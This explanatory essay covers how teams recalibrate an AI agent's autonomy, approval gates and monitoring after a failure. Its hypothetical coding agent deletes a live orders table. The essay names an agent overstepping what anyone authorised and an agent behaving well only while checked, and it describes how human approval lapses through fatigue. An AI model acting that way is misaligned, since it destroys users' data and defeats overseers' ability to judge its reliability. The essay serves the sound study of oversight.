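# How people adjust an AI agent's autonomy after it fails

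## What changes when an AI agent fails

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers. An operational failure occurs when an agent's action in real use causes damage, breaks a rule or goes beyond what anyone authorised. The people responsible for the agent then have to decide how much it may still do on its own and how closely to watch it. They usually have to decide again weeks or months later, because restrictions slow the work down and the agent may have done nothing wrong since.

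In a hypothetical case, a small software company gives a coding agent access to its code and database, and the agent works well for five months. It fixes bugs, writes tests and occasionally alters a database table. On an ordinary day it takes about 200 actions, of which perhaps four touch the database. Then an engineer asks it to clear out old test data. The agent, connected to the live database instead of the test copy, deletes the table of customer orders. The company restores the table from the previous night's backup but loses most of a day's orders.

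The team could withdraw the agent and go back to writing the code by hand. It could keep the agent but have an engineer approve each of its 200 daily actions in advance, or only the four that touch the database. Or it could leave the permissions as they were, take backups every hour instead of every night, and set an alarm for when a table suddenly shrinks.

Which of these responses makes sense depends on what the team thinks went wrong. Withdrawal makes sense if they think the deletion exposed a fault in everything the agent does, while hourly backups make sense if they think anyone with access to a live database, human or not, will eventually delete something. They can choose between such beliefs partly by calculation, because the agent's five months of correct work is also evidence.

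### Granted autonomy and oversight

Granted autonomy is what an agent may do without a person approving it first. People can set it high or low for the same agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose it separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a weak agent can have a lot if its job is narrow and simple.

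Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, who can only switch the agent off. When the hypothetical team starts approving database commands, its engineers become approvers for those commands, although the model and its tools are unchanged. The team could also take away the agent's database password, which Feng and colleagues would call a cut in agency, meaning what the agent has the means to do. Either way, the agent can do less on its own, so granted autonomy falls.

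Oversight is the checking that people do before, during or after an agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it to include every mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An alarm that goes off when a database table shrinks is a form of oversight. A backup is not, strictly speaking, because it limits the damage from the next mistake without anyone checking more closely.

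After a failure, granted autonomy usually shrinks at once and later recovers in part, while oversight increases sharply and then relaxes. The invented team might approve every database command for six weeks, then let the agent work on the test copy without approval again, but permanently keep the approval step for live deletions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something like this later relaxation, with developers easing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. But a team that only adds monitoring increases oversight without changing autonomy, and a team that withdraws the agent has nothing left to oversee.

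### Three measures of recovery

After an agent fails, people's stated trust in it, how much they check its work, and the permissions they give it can each change and recover at different rates. Two months after the deletion, a manager who wants to know whether the team has got over it might get three different answers by asking the engineers how far they trust the agent, counting how many of its changes an engineer actually reads, and looking at its permission settings.

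*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as behaviour. Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the system, so an operator may trust a machine and still leave it switched off. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) draws a similar distinction for automated cars, separating the trust a driver reports from the intention to delegate, actual use and the driver's understanding of the car's limits. A pleasant conversation with the car after a driving failure could restore the driver's acceptance before the driving improves, so Feng wants researchers to judge recovery by the driver's later choices about the capability that failed.

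After an AI agent fails, a person may remain willing to delegate to it but check its work more closely. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, P034, from a survey of 73 experienced agent users. An agent had changed more than P034 asked for, and P034 threw all of its work away and redid the fix by hand. P034 rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate such work again. But P034 also stopped relying on the agent's own summary and made a habit of reading the diff, the line-by-line list of what changed, before accepting anything. A question about willingness to delegate would have missed this new habit.

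P034 had also begun writing more explicit instructions about a task's scope. Mittal and colleagues classify changes to instructions separately from changes to permissions and verification. This distinction matters for measurement because a team that adds "never touch the live database" to its agent's instructions has responded to the failure, but that response will not appear in a count of approvals or a copy of the settings.

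People can also loosen an agent's permissions without supervising it less. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, users can turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures show how behavior varies with experience, not how it changes after a failure, and people who kept using the product may differ from those who stopped. Still,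 the settings alone would have suggested that the experienced users were supervising less.

People also do the reverse, keeping the approval step but checking less carefully. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a test in which the organisers replaced one ordinary permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Although all 1,053 paid testers were asked for approval, only 13.6% refused the command. Anthropic published this figure in support of its own automated alternative, so independent confirmation would be useful. A log of the approvals would not reveal the problem either, because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a record that holds only "accept" or "reject"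 looks the same whether the reviewer read carefully or clicked through.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an agent, or the autonomy they grant it, matches the agent's reliability at the task. Over-trust means expecting more of the agent than it can deliver, and under-trust (Lee and See write "distrust") means expecting less. Either can do harm. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and risked losing their benefits. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called over-reliance "misuse", and "disuse" is the usual word for rejecting a system that works.

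Whether a fall in trust after a failure is good or bad therefore depends on where trust stood before and on which task is at issue. The invented team may have been right to trust the agent's bug fixes and wrong to trust its handling of the database. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust tracks a system's separate functions instead of the system as a whole. When functional specificity is high, the deleted table lowers the engineers' trust in the agent's database work but not in its tests, whereas when it is low, they doubt the tests as well.

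To judge whether someone's trust is well calibrated, researchers need to know how reliable the system was, which a trust questionnaire alone does not show. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 418 people in the United Kingdom each judged 15 predictions from a program that classifies skin lesions, and the researchers knew the correct answers. The participants' judgements did not get closer to the program's real performance as they worked through the cases, and they had trouble telling trust, trustworthiness and accuracy apart. The program made predictions but took no actions, and 15 cases gave participants little experience with it. An engineer who has worked with an agent for five months has seen far more cases, but the agent succeeded in almost all of them, so they teach the engineer little about where it will fail.

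### Blanket and targeted gates

A review gate is a point at which an action waits for approval. A blanket gate covers all of an agent's actions, including kinds it has always done correctly. A targeted gate covers only the kind of action that failed, or actions above a set level of risk. For the invented team, a blanket gate means 200 approvals a day and a targeted gate means four.

The blanket gate can be a product's default rather than a reaction to a failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and command, though users could skip permission checks entirely. Auto mode is a middle option in which a classifier program checks each action before it runs and tries to catch destructive ones. According to Willison, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode widens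 granted autonomy because no person approves ordinary actions, although the classifier still checks them.

Some users ask for targeted control even when no serious failure has prompted it. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of people using a general-purpose agent, wanted to set the agent's autonomy task by task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes gates that send an agent's actions to a reviewer. Some gates respond to types of action listed in advance, and others to events during the run, such as unusual behaviour or mounting cost. The paper also warns that reviewers do worse when requests come too often or under time pressure.

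A targeted gate requires someone to decide what kind of action failed. In the invented case, it might be "database changes", "deletions", or "anything nobody can undo". If the agent failed because it mistook the live system for the test copy, the same confusion could lead it to email real customers during a test, and a gate on database commands would not stop the emails. A blanket gate doesn't require anyone to diagnose the failure. That is a fair argument for using one in the first days after a failure, but the argument is weaker once someone has found the cause.

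Both kinds of gate also miss some failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents with deployed systems into 12 types of failure, and some of these failures would have got past an approval checkpoint. Every type occurred at both of the autonomy levels compared, but the failures differed between the levels in their form, how far they reached and whether anyone could undo them.

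### Before, during and after an action

Approval before an action is the only form of checking that could have saved the orders table, and only if the engineer saw which database the command would reach. The plan to "clear out old test data" was harmless, but the command targeted the wrong database. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. The phrase "human in the loop" suggests a single safeguard, but it covers both approving a plan and approving the exact command.

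Monitoring during the work lets a person stop an agent that has strayed from its task, such as one that has spent an hour rewriting files nobody mentioned, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes half a second. It also makes the agent less useful, because someone who must watch continuously cannot do much else. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for ways to give people control before the agent acts and after it has finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversee the whole task by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing its output.

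Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits code well, since an engineer who dislikes an edit can reverse it, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can reverse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists changes to production databases among the cases where later review may not be enough on its own and the agent may have to ask first. Hourly backups make a deletion easier to reverse, so a team that has them can reasonably let the agent do more database work without asking and review it afterwards.

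### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can be used to calculate how much checking a failure would justify for someone with given beliefs and costs, but they don't show what people actually do. Experiments can isolate the effect of a failure by comparing people who experienced one with people who did not, though usually in a single session and with little at stake. Surveys and interviews can reveal reasons and lasting habits, but they depend on memory. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example without any prompting, only 36 of their 73 participants described a specific experience that counted as a failure of this kind. Usage records cover far more behaviour than surveys can, but they do not measure trust, and Anthropic acknowledges that its customers may review an agent's work in places the company cannot see. Cases from companies and laboratories can trace one failure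 from the damage to the resulting restriction, and sometimes to the end of that restriction, but the account usually comes from the organisation that had the failure. Written rules record what an organisation has promised to do after a failure, but they are poor evidence that anyone did it.

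## How much checking a failure justifies

The hypothetical company's agent had completed roughly 400 database actions, about four a day for five months, before it deleted the orders table. We can use probability theory to weigh those successful actions against the deletion, and a second short calculation to determine which actions should then require an engineer's approval.

### One failure after 400 clean actions

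Suppose the engineers guessed on the first day that the agent would get about one database action in a hundred badly wrong. Statisticians often represent such a guess, and how firmly someone holds it, with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of failures and successes. Its mean is the failures divided by the total, so Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1/100. It carries about as much weight as 100 observed actions. Each new failure adds one to the first parameter, and each new success adds one to the second.

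After 400 clean actions the distribution is Beta(1, 499), and the estimated failure rate is 1/500, or 0.2%. The deletion changes the distribution to Beta(2, 499), which roughly doubles the estimate to 2/501, or about 0.4%. The agent needs 499 more clean actions to bring the estimate back to 0.2% (2/1,000), which takes about six months at four a day.

A fast fall and a slow recovery can therefore be rational. The engineers expected each clean action, so one more barely changes their estimate of the failure rate, whereas the failure moves it 499 times as far. Recovery takes longer if the agent looked more reliable before it failed. If its estimated failure rate was m before the failure, it needs 1/m − 1 clean actions to return to that rate. An agent that people expected to fail one time in 20 would need 19 clean actions.

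But the agent's earlier record still counts. The 0.4% estimate is the same as the team's estimate after about 150 clean actions, and it is still well below the first day's 1%. Putting the agent back on its first-day restrictions would ignore that evidence, so the company needs a reason to think it no longer applies.

The size of the jump also depends on how firm the first guess was. Beta(10, 990) has the same mean of 1% but ten times the weight, and engineers might start with it if they had seen other customers' records. After 400 clean actions the estimate is 0.71%, and the deletion raises it only to 0.79%. So one engineer could double her estimate and a colleague could raise his by a tenth without either making an error.

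Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used the same mathematics to predict people's trust. In their model, each success adds a weight to one count and each failure adds a different weight to the other, with weights that vary from person to person. They fitted the weights to trust ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, and failures generally weighed more than successes. With the weights in one of their illustrations (20 for a success, 50 for a failure), trust in a drone that is right 90% of the time would settle at 78%. The unequal weights cause this lasting under-trust, but trust can fall quickly after a failure even when the weights are equal, so a steep drop in an experiment doesn't by itself show that someone overreacted.

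### When an approval pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action goes wrong, L the loss if it does, d the share of faults a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the company pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average from the faults the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when p × d × L is greater than c.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. The rule uses the errors that remain after review instead of the share caught, and the paper concludes that fields whose errors do different amounts of harm need different confidence thresholds.

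If a review takes four minutes of an engineer's time at $75 an hour, c is $5. With d at 0.8, the rule gives a break-even loss, above which an action deserves approval:

| Record of database actions | Estimated failure rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | $625 |
| 400 clean | 0.2% | $3,125 |
| 400 clean, then one failure | 0.4% | about $1,570 |
| 250 more clean after the failure | 0.27% | about $2,350 |
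| 499 more clean after the failure | 0.2% | $3,125 |

The failure changes whether approval is worthwhile only for actions that could lose between $1,570 and $3,125. Approval was already worthwhile for actions that could lose more, and it still isn't for those that could lose less. If losing a day's orders costs the company $8,000, an approval was worth $12.80 even before the deletion, and it cost $5. The engineers probably underestimated L. They may have thought a clean-up command could cost a few hundred dollars at worst because they didn't realise it could reach the orders table. I suspect that this is common after real failures, and finding out that a loss is 20 times larger than expected matters far more than a doubling of p.

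Requiring approval for every action is a poor choice on these numbers. It costs $1,000 a day, while approving only the four database actions costs $20. If a bad edit among the other 196 actions costs $50 to find and undo, a $5 review pays for itself only if the agent gets more than one edit in eight wrong.

Other precautions can also replace approval. *CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that use software tools, estimates the failure probability and consequence of each proposed tool call. It then selects the form of checking with the lowest total of remaining expected harm, computing cost and interaction cost. Backups are another alternative because they reduce L. If hourly backups cut the cost of a deletion from $8,000 to $1,000, the company can drop the approval step for that command even at the higher failure rate.

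The weakest number in the calculation is d, the share of faults that reviewers catch. If d were only 13.6%, the refusal rate in the test that Willison described, the break-even loss after the failure would be about $9,200, and reviewing the $8,000 deletion would no longer be worth the engineer's time. Requiring approval for every action could itself lower d through approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring d by slipping known errors into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends capping each reviewer's load.

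Under the cost rule, weak human review is a reason to review less and find another safeguard, but it pushes a team that has promised a fixed level of reliability towards reviewing everything. *READY or Not* (2026) tests whether agents qualify for business use. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases sent to review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. Of the 496 policies, 311 sent every case to a person, which leaves the agent hardly in use.

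### What a clean record rules out

People who distrust the first-day guess can work from the clean record alone. If an agent fails with probability p on each action, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the "rule of three", because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and credited the formula to Hanley.

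For the agent's first 400 database actions, the bound is 0.75%, nearly four times the Beta estimate. Using the bound in the review rule would lower the break-even loss to about $830, so the team would review many more actions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. The review rule needs the failure rate the team expects, averaged over its uncertainty, rather than the highest rate the agent could plausibly have.

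The rule of three is most useful when the record is short. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, and that ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes 598 clean approvals. Their company sells a product that gates agents' actions, but anyone can check the arithmetic. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, similarly requires a few hundred clean runs to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1%.

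A run should count as clean only if it also caused no harm. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), one task counted as passed in all 32 runs but caused damage in four. Many other tasks showed no damage in eight runs, but the upper limit on their damage rate was still 36.9%.

Another problem is that the 499 clean actions the company's agent needs for its recovery will happen under the new gate. If an engineer reads every command and rejects the bad ones, the record partly reflects the engineer's judgment. Taneja and Weber acknowledge this problem with their method and know of no way to correct for it from the approval record alone. Counting every rejected command as a failure would help, but it would miss the times when the engineer steered the agent away from trouble before it proposed anything.

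### When one failure casts doubt on everything

So far the calculation has treated database actions as a separate group with a constant failure rate and independent failures. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and a defender of the blanket gate will say that nobody knows right after a failure whether they hold.

The long record is some evidence that the deletion did not come from a cause that affects everything the agent does. The agent had carried out about 19,600 other actions, and if none did harm, the rule of three puts their failure rate below about 0.015%. A fault that had been present throughout and affected all actions equally would have shown up long before. The deletion could still have come from a new fault, or from one that only rare circumstances trigger.

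Suppose the supplier had installed a new model the night before, and the engineers thought there was a 20% chance that it had a fault that made it fail at 10% of its actions. A failure is 50 times as likely with such a fault (10%) as without it (0.2%). By Bayes' rule, one failure raises the probability of the fault from 20% to about 93%. The expected failure rate is then about 9% for every kind of action, and the break-even loss falls below $70, so requiring approval for nearly every action makes sense that morning.

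A blanket gate does not make sense for long. A fault of that size would make 50 clean actions in a row very unlikely, so after 50 clean actions the probability of the fault drops to about 6%. The agent gets through 50 actions in a couple of hours, and reviewing them costs $250. A milder fault that spoils 1% of actions would take hundreds of actions to rule out, but at that rate reviewing a $50 edit is worth only 40 cents. So shared faults bad enough to justify reviewing cheap edits also show up quickly. I think this is the best formal argument for a blanket gate, and it supports keeping one for hours or days.

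If nothing had changed recently, the engineers might have put the chance of such a fault at one in a thousand. The deletion would raise it to about 5%, and the break-even loss for ordinary actions would be about $1,300. That justifies extending the gate to every kind of action where a mistake would be expensive, such as emailing all customers, but not to edits where a mistake would be cheap. A fault with a rare trigger also justifies a wider gate. If the agent confuses live systems with test copies, the gate should cover every action that reaches a live system. The exception is an agent that behaves well only while people are checking, because people would learn almost nothing from its clean actions under review.

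After a repair or a change of model, engineers must decide how much of the old record still counts. If they discard it entirely, the estimated failure rate returns to 1% and the break-even loss to $625. If they count each old action as a quarter of a new one, the estimate is about 0.6% and the break-even loss about $1,000. A repair can therefore raise the estimated failure rate, because the engineers throw out 400 successes along with one failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical limits on agents' risk from clean records, says that such limits hold only under assumptions about modelling and about carrying results over to new conditions, and that audits don't test those assumptions.

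Only the new model is a reason to widen the gate, because it affects every kind of action, while the corrected database connection affects just one. Even with a new model, $50 edits are far below $625. The team can get new evidence without waiting six months by running the repaired agent overnight on several hundred clean-up jobs, using a copy of the database. How much those runs count depends on how closely the copy resembles the live system, and the original failure involved a difference between the two.

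Failures may also cluster. An agent that has mistaken the live database for the test copy may act on the same mistake again soon after, so the team should stop that session or require approval for every action until it ends. Clustering also makes the agent's earlier record weaker evidence. If the 400 actions came from 80 sessions, and errors tend to affect whole sessions, the record is closer to 80 trials than to 400, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 4% per session.

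*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple model of errors that spread. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the cost per action is c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where β describes how fast errors propagate through other unreviewed actions. When β is zero, reviewing everything minimizes cost if h exceeds c, and reviewing nothing does otherwise. When β is 1.5 and h is 30% of c, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed minimizes cost. Spreading errors can therefore justify reviewing some actions, here about a fifth, that wouldn't merit review individually. The book presents the model as conceptual and doesn't estimate any of its terms.

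### Inspection rules from factories

Manufacturers have long had to decide how much to inspect after finding a defect. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for goods that come off a line one at a time. As described in *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), an inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row, i, are free of defects. He then checks only a fraction, f, of the units. When he finds a defect, he goes back to checking every unit until he again has i clean ones in a row.

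The inspector checks more units when the line is producing more defects. With i at 100 and f at one in ten, he checks about 12% of units when 0.2% are defective, 46% when 2% are, and 95% when 5% are. Few defects get through on a good line because there are few to begin with, and few get through on a bad line because he checks nearly everything. The most get through at a defect rate in between, where about 1.1% of all units leave the factory defective, provided that he replaces every bad unit he finds. Dodge designed his plan around this ceiling, which is called the "average outgoing quality limit".

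After a single defect, Dodge's plan inspects every unit on the line. Those units are all the same product, so the equivalent for an agent is a targeted gate on every database command, not a blanket gate on every action. The plan is a precedent for a strict targeted gate with an exit condition, the stated test that ends a restriction.

Dodge assumed a process in "statistical control", which Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as one where every item has the same chance of being defective, independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without this assumption, but a higher one. The worst case is a line that makes only perfect units during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. With the numbers above, an average of nine bad units would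 slip through before the inspector found one, and the next 100 units would be perfect. Undetected bad units would then make up about 8% of the total, instead of 1.1%. An agent that behaved well only under full review would resemble this worst case.

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), better known as MIL-STD-105E, sets normal, tightened and reduced levels of inspection for goods delivered in batches, or "lots". Inspection starts at normal. It moves to tightened when inspectors reject two out of five or fewer consecutive lots, and returns to normal after they accept five in a row. A supplier can qualify for reduced inspection with ten accepted lots, few enough defects in the samples and steady production, but one rejected lot ends it. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the purchaser stops using the procedure until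 the supplier has taken corrective action, then resumes at the tightened level.

This scheme reacts more slowly than Dodge's, because one bad lot under normal inspection doesn't change the level of inspection. Inspectors must also apply the switching rules to each class of defect separately, so a run of scratched casings doesn't tighten the inspection of their wiring. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, sensibly requires the supplier to have corrected the cause of the defects, as well as having five lots in a row accepted, before inspection returns to normal.

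The civilian standard ISO 2859-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), descends from MIL-STD-105 (Vandenbemden, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026). The switching rules in the new edition (ISO, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, 2026) are meant to protect the customer automatically when quality falls and to reward consistently good quality with less inspection. The edition also adds a further level at which inspectors skip some lots entirely. Where there are several producers or production processes, inspectors apply the standard to each separately.

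Several differences between manufactured goods and an agent's actions weaken the analogy. Under MIL-STD-105E, each lot should consist of similar units made under essentially the same conditions, but an agent's database commands differ from one another and its supplier may replace the model at any time. The standard is also unsuitable for defect rates below 0.01%, which people may well want for irreversible actions. Goods can be inspected before the customer receives them, while an agent's unreviewed command takes effect at once. Mikami (1956) notes in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that Dodge's plan suits only inspection that leaves the product intact. Reading a command before it runs meets that condition, but some faults appear only when the command runs. Limiting the average proportion of defects also offers little protection when one defect can destroy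 the orders table.

### Sampling an agent's work

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling to a stream of AI decisions, each with a confidence score, without assuming a steady process. An auditor reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. This is meant to keep the share of errors that escape review near a chosen level, even if the system changes over time or adapts to past audits.

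Their simplest method moves the threshold only when an audit finds an error. If a random spot check finds an error among the confident decisions, the threshold rises steeply, because other such errors have probably escaped. If the error was among the decisions already due for review, the threshold falls slightly. With spot checks on 5% of confident decisions and a target of 10% escaped errors, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall. Here too, checking increases fast and relaxes slowly, but with this method clean decisions do nothing to relax it. An error that review would have caught anyway also doesn't lead to more review. This distinction is useful to a team deciding how to react to a near miss.

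The method requires that the auditor catch every error and that errors be fairly common, and the hypothetical company cannot meet either condition. With 5% spot checks, at least 200 errors would have to occur before the method could guarantee an escaped share within ten percentage points of its target. At a failure rate of 0.2%, 200 errors would take 100,000 actions, or about a century of database work at four actions a day. Gibbs and colleagues propose another error measure for settings where errors are rare.

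Random audits in general have this weakness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people still understand research done by AI, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the audited items would fail. If only 0.2% would fail, it takes about 2,300 audits to have the same chance. A few random checks are worthwhile for the 196 low-stakes actions a day, where frequent small errors are the main concern, and they take far less work than a gate on every action. Of the four database commands, the company has to read each one that could lose more than the break-even amount, or reduce the possible loss.

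## Experiments on trust and checking after a failure

People who watch a system fail rarely calculate a break-even loss before deciding what to do next. For more than thirty years, researchers have run experiments on how people respond, first with simulated factories and forecasting programs, then with robots, and recently with AI agents. Most measure how far trust falls or how closely people check the system afterwards, and few last long enough to show a full recovery.

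### Operators and automatic controllers

In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. The operators could control the plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Faults occurred during the experiment, and Lee and Moray studied how the operators' trust changed and which kind of control they chose.

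Lee and Moray used time-series analysis to build a "trust transfer function". A transfer function describes how one quantity responds over time to another, so it can separate the size of a response from its duration. Suppose one operator loses 35 points of trust on the day of a fault and is back to normal the next morning, while another loses 5 points for a whole week. Both average a loss of 5 points a day over the week, but a manager deciding when to lift a restriction needs to know which pattern the team follows.

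They also suggested a model in which operators choose between manual and automatic control based on their trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Two people who lose the same amount of trust can therefore react differently. In the hypothetical company, an engineer who writes database commands every week might take that work back from the agent, while a colleague who has never written one might keep using the agent despite having doubts about it. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, continued this work with four experiments in the same simulated plant.

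Operators also took control more readily than they gave it up. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic, and they kept control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. A team that takes a task away from an agent may likewise keep it out of habit, even if nobody still distrusts the agent.

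Muir and Moray ran two experiments on a similar simulated process. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more. Someone who loses trust can therefore use the system less or watch it more closely, so researchers who measure only monitoring could mistake a person who has stopped using the system for one who is indifferent to its failure.

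### The same mistake by a person and a program

How much trust people lose also depends on whether a person or an algorithm made the mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People were especially reluctant to use the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

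Many participants gave more weight to the algorithm's visible errors than to its better record, which they had also seen. It can be reasonable to respond differently to a person's error and an algorithm's. A person may learn from an error, while a fixed formula will repeat it whenever the same circumstances arise. People also start with different expectations, and under the Beta model the same failure lowers a weakly held estimate further than a firmly held one. But neither point explains why someone would choose the forecaster with the worse record.

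The hypothetical company could easily make this mistake. If an engineer had deleted the orders table, the team would probably have restored the backup, added a warning to the live database and let her carry on. If the team withdraws the agent for the same error, the work goes back to people who may delete tables just as often. The relevant comparison is between the agent's failure rate and that of whoever would otherwise do the job. The analogy with the forecasting experiments is limited, because a forecasting algorithm only produces numbers, while an agent also takes actions. The participants also had to choose one forecaster or the other, whereas a team can keep an agent and review part of its work.

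People may keep using a system they know is imperfect if they have a little control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants had a financial incentive to forecast well and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A review gate gives people similar power over an agent's actions, so it might stop a team from abandoning a useful agent after a failure, even if the reviewers catch few faults. The cost rule above leaves out this benefit, which would justify a quick review of a few actions better than a laborious review of every action.

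### Repeated mistakes and attempts at repair

In a 2023 study, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan tested whether what a robot says after a mistake can repair people's trust in it. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, 240 participants worked on a task with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. By the third mistake, none of the four had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in the participants' eyes.

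The result doesn't show that people gave up on the robot after three mistakes, although Robert linked it to the saying "three strikes and you're out". Trust can recover most of the way without recovering fully. It's also unclear that trust should have recovered fully after the third apology, because three mistakes in a short session are good evidence that a robot is prone to mistakes, and an apology isn't evidence that anyone has fixed the cause. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust.

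He also worries that people who work around a robot may never find out that it has improved. This problem is worse when people withdraw a system than when they supervise it. An agent whose database commands wait for approval still proposes commands, and engineers can count how many were sound. A withdrawn agent produces no such record, so the team would have to test it separately or restore its access without evidence that it had improved.

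### Whether distrust spreads

If one part of a system fails, people may doubt only that part or the whole system. Keller and Rice (2010) compared these possibilities in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*. In a simulated flight task, participants tracked a target while monitoring gauges with the help of automated aids, some perfectly reliable and others not. They treated a perfect aid much as they treated an unreliable one, as though they had a single level of trust for the whole system.

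Lee and See would describe this as low functional specificity. It would lead engineers to review all of an agent's work, including bug fixes, because of a database error. But the two gauge aids had more in common than an agent's tests and database commands do. They did the same kind of job in the same cockpit, so a participant could reasonably treat the failure of one as a warning about the other, at least at first.

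People seem to separate the parts more sharply when the parts differ and it is clear which one erred. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to play a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In half of the six versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. The adviser later found the error by checking a rule book, asking an AI assistant to check the schedule, or receiving an automatic warning from the assistant. Every version ended with a correct schedule.

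The error lowered trust in the adviser even though it caused no harm. When no AI was involved, participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness at about 85 out of 100 without an error and 64 with one. Their willingness to use the adviser again fell from 6.4 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. When the adviser called on the AI, trustworthiness fell from 83 to 67 and willingness from 6.1 to 4.9. With automatic warnings, willingness fell less, from 5.9 to 5.3, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant.

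When the adviser erred, participants' ratings of the AI assistant did not change significantly, but they rated the adviser and assistant as a team lower on two of three measures. They lost trust mainly in the adviser and, to a lesser extent, in the team.

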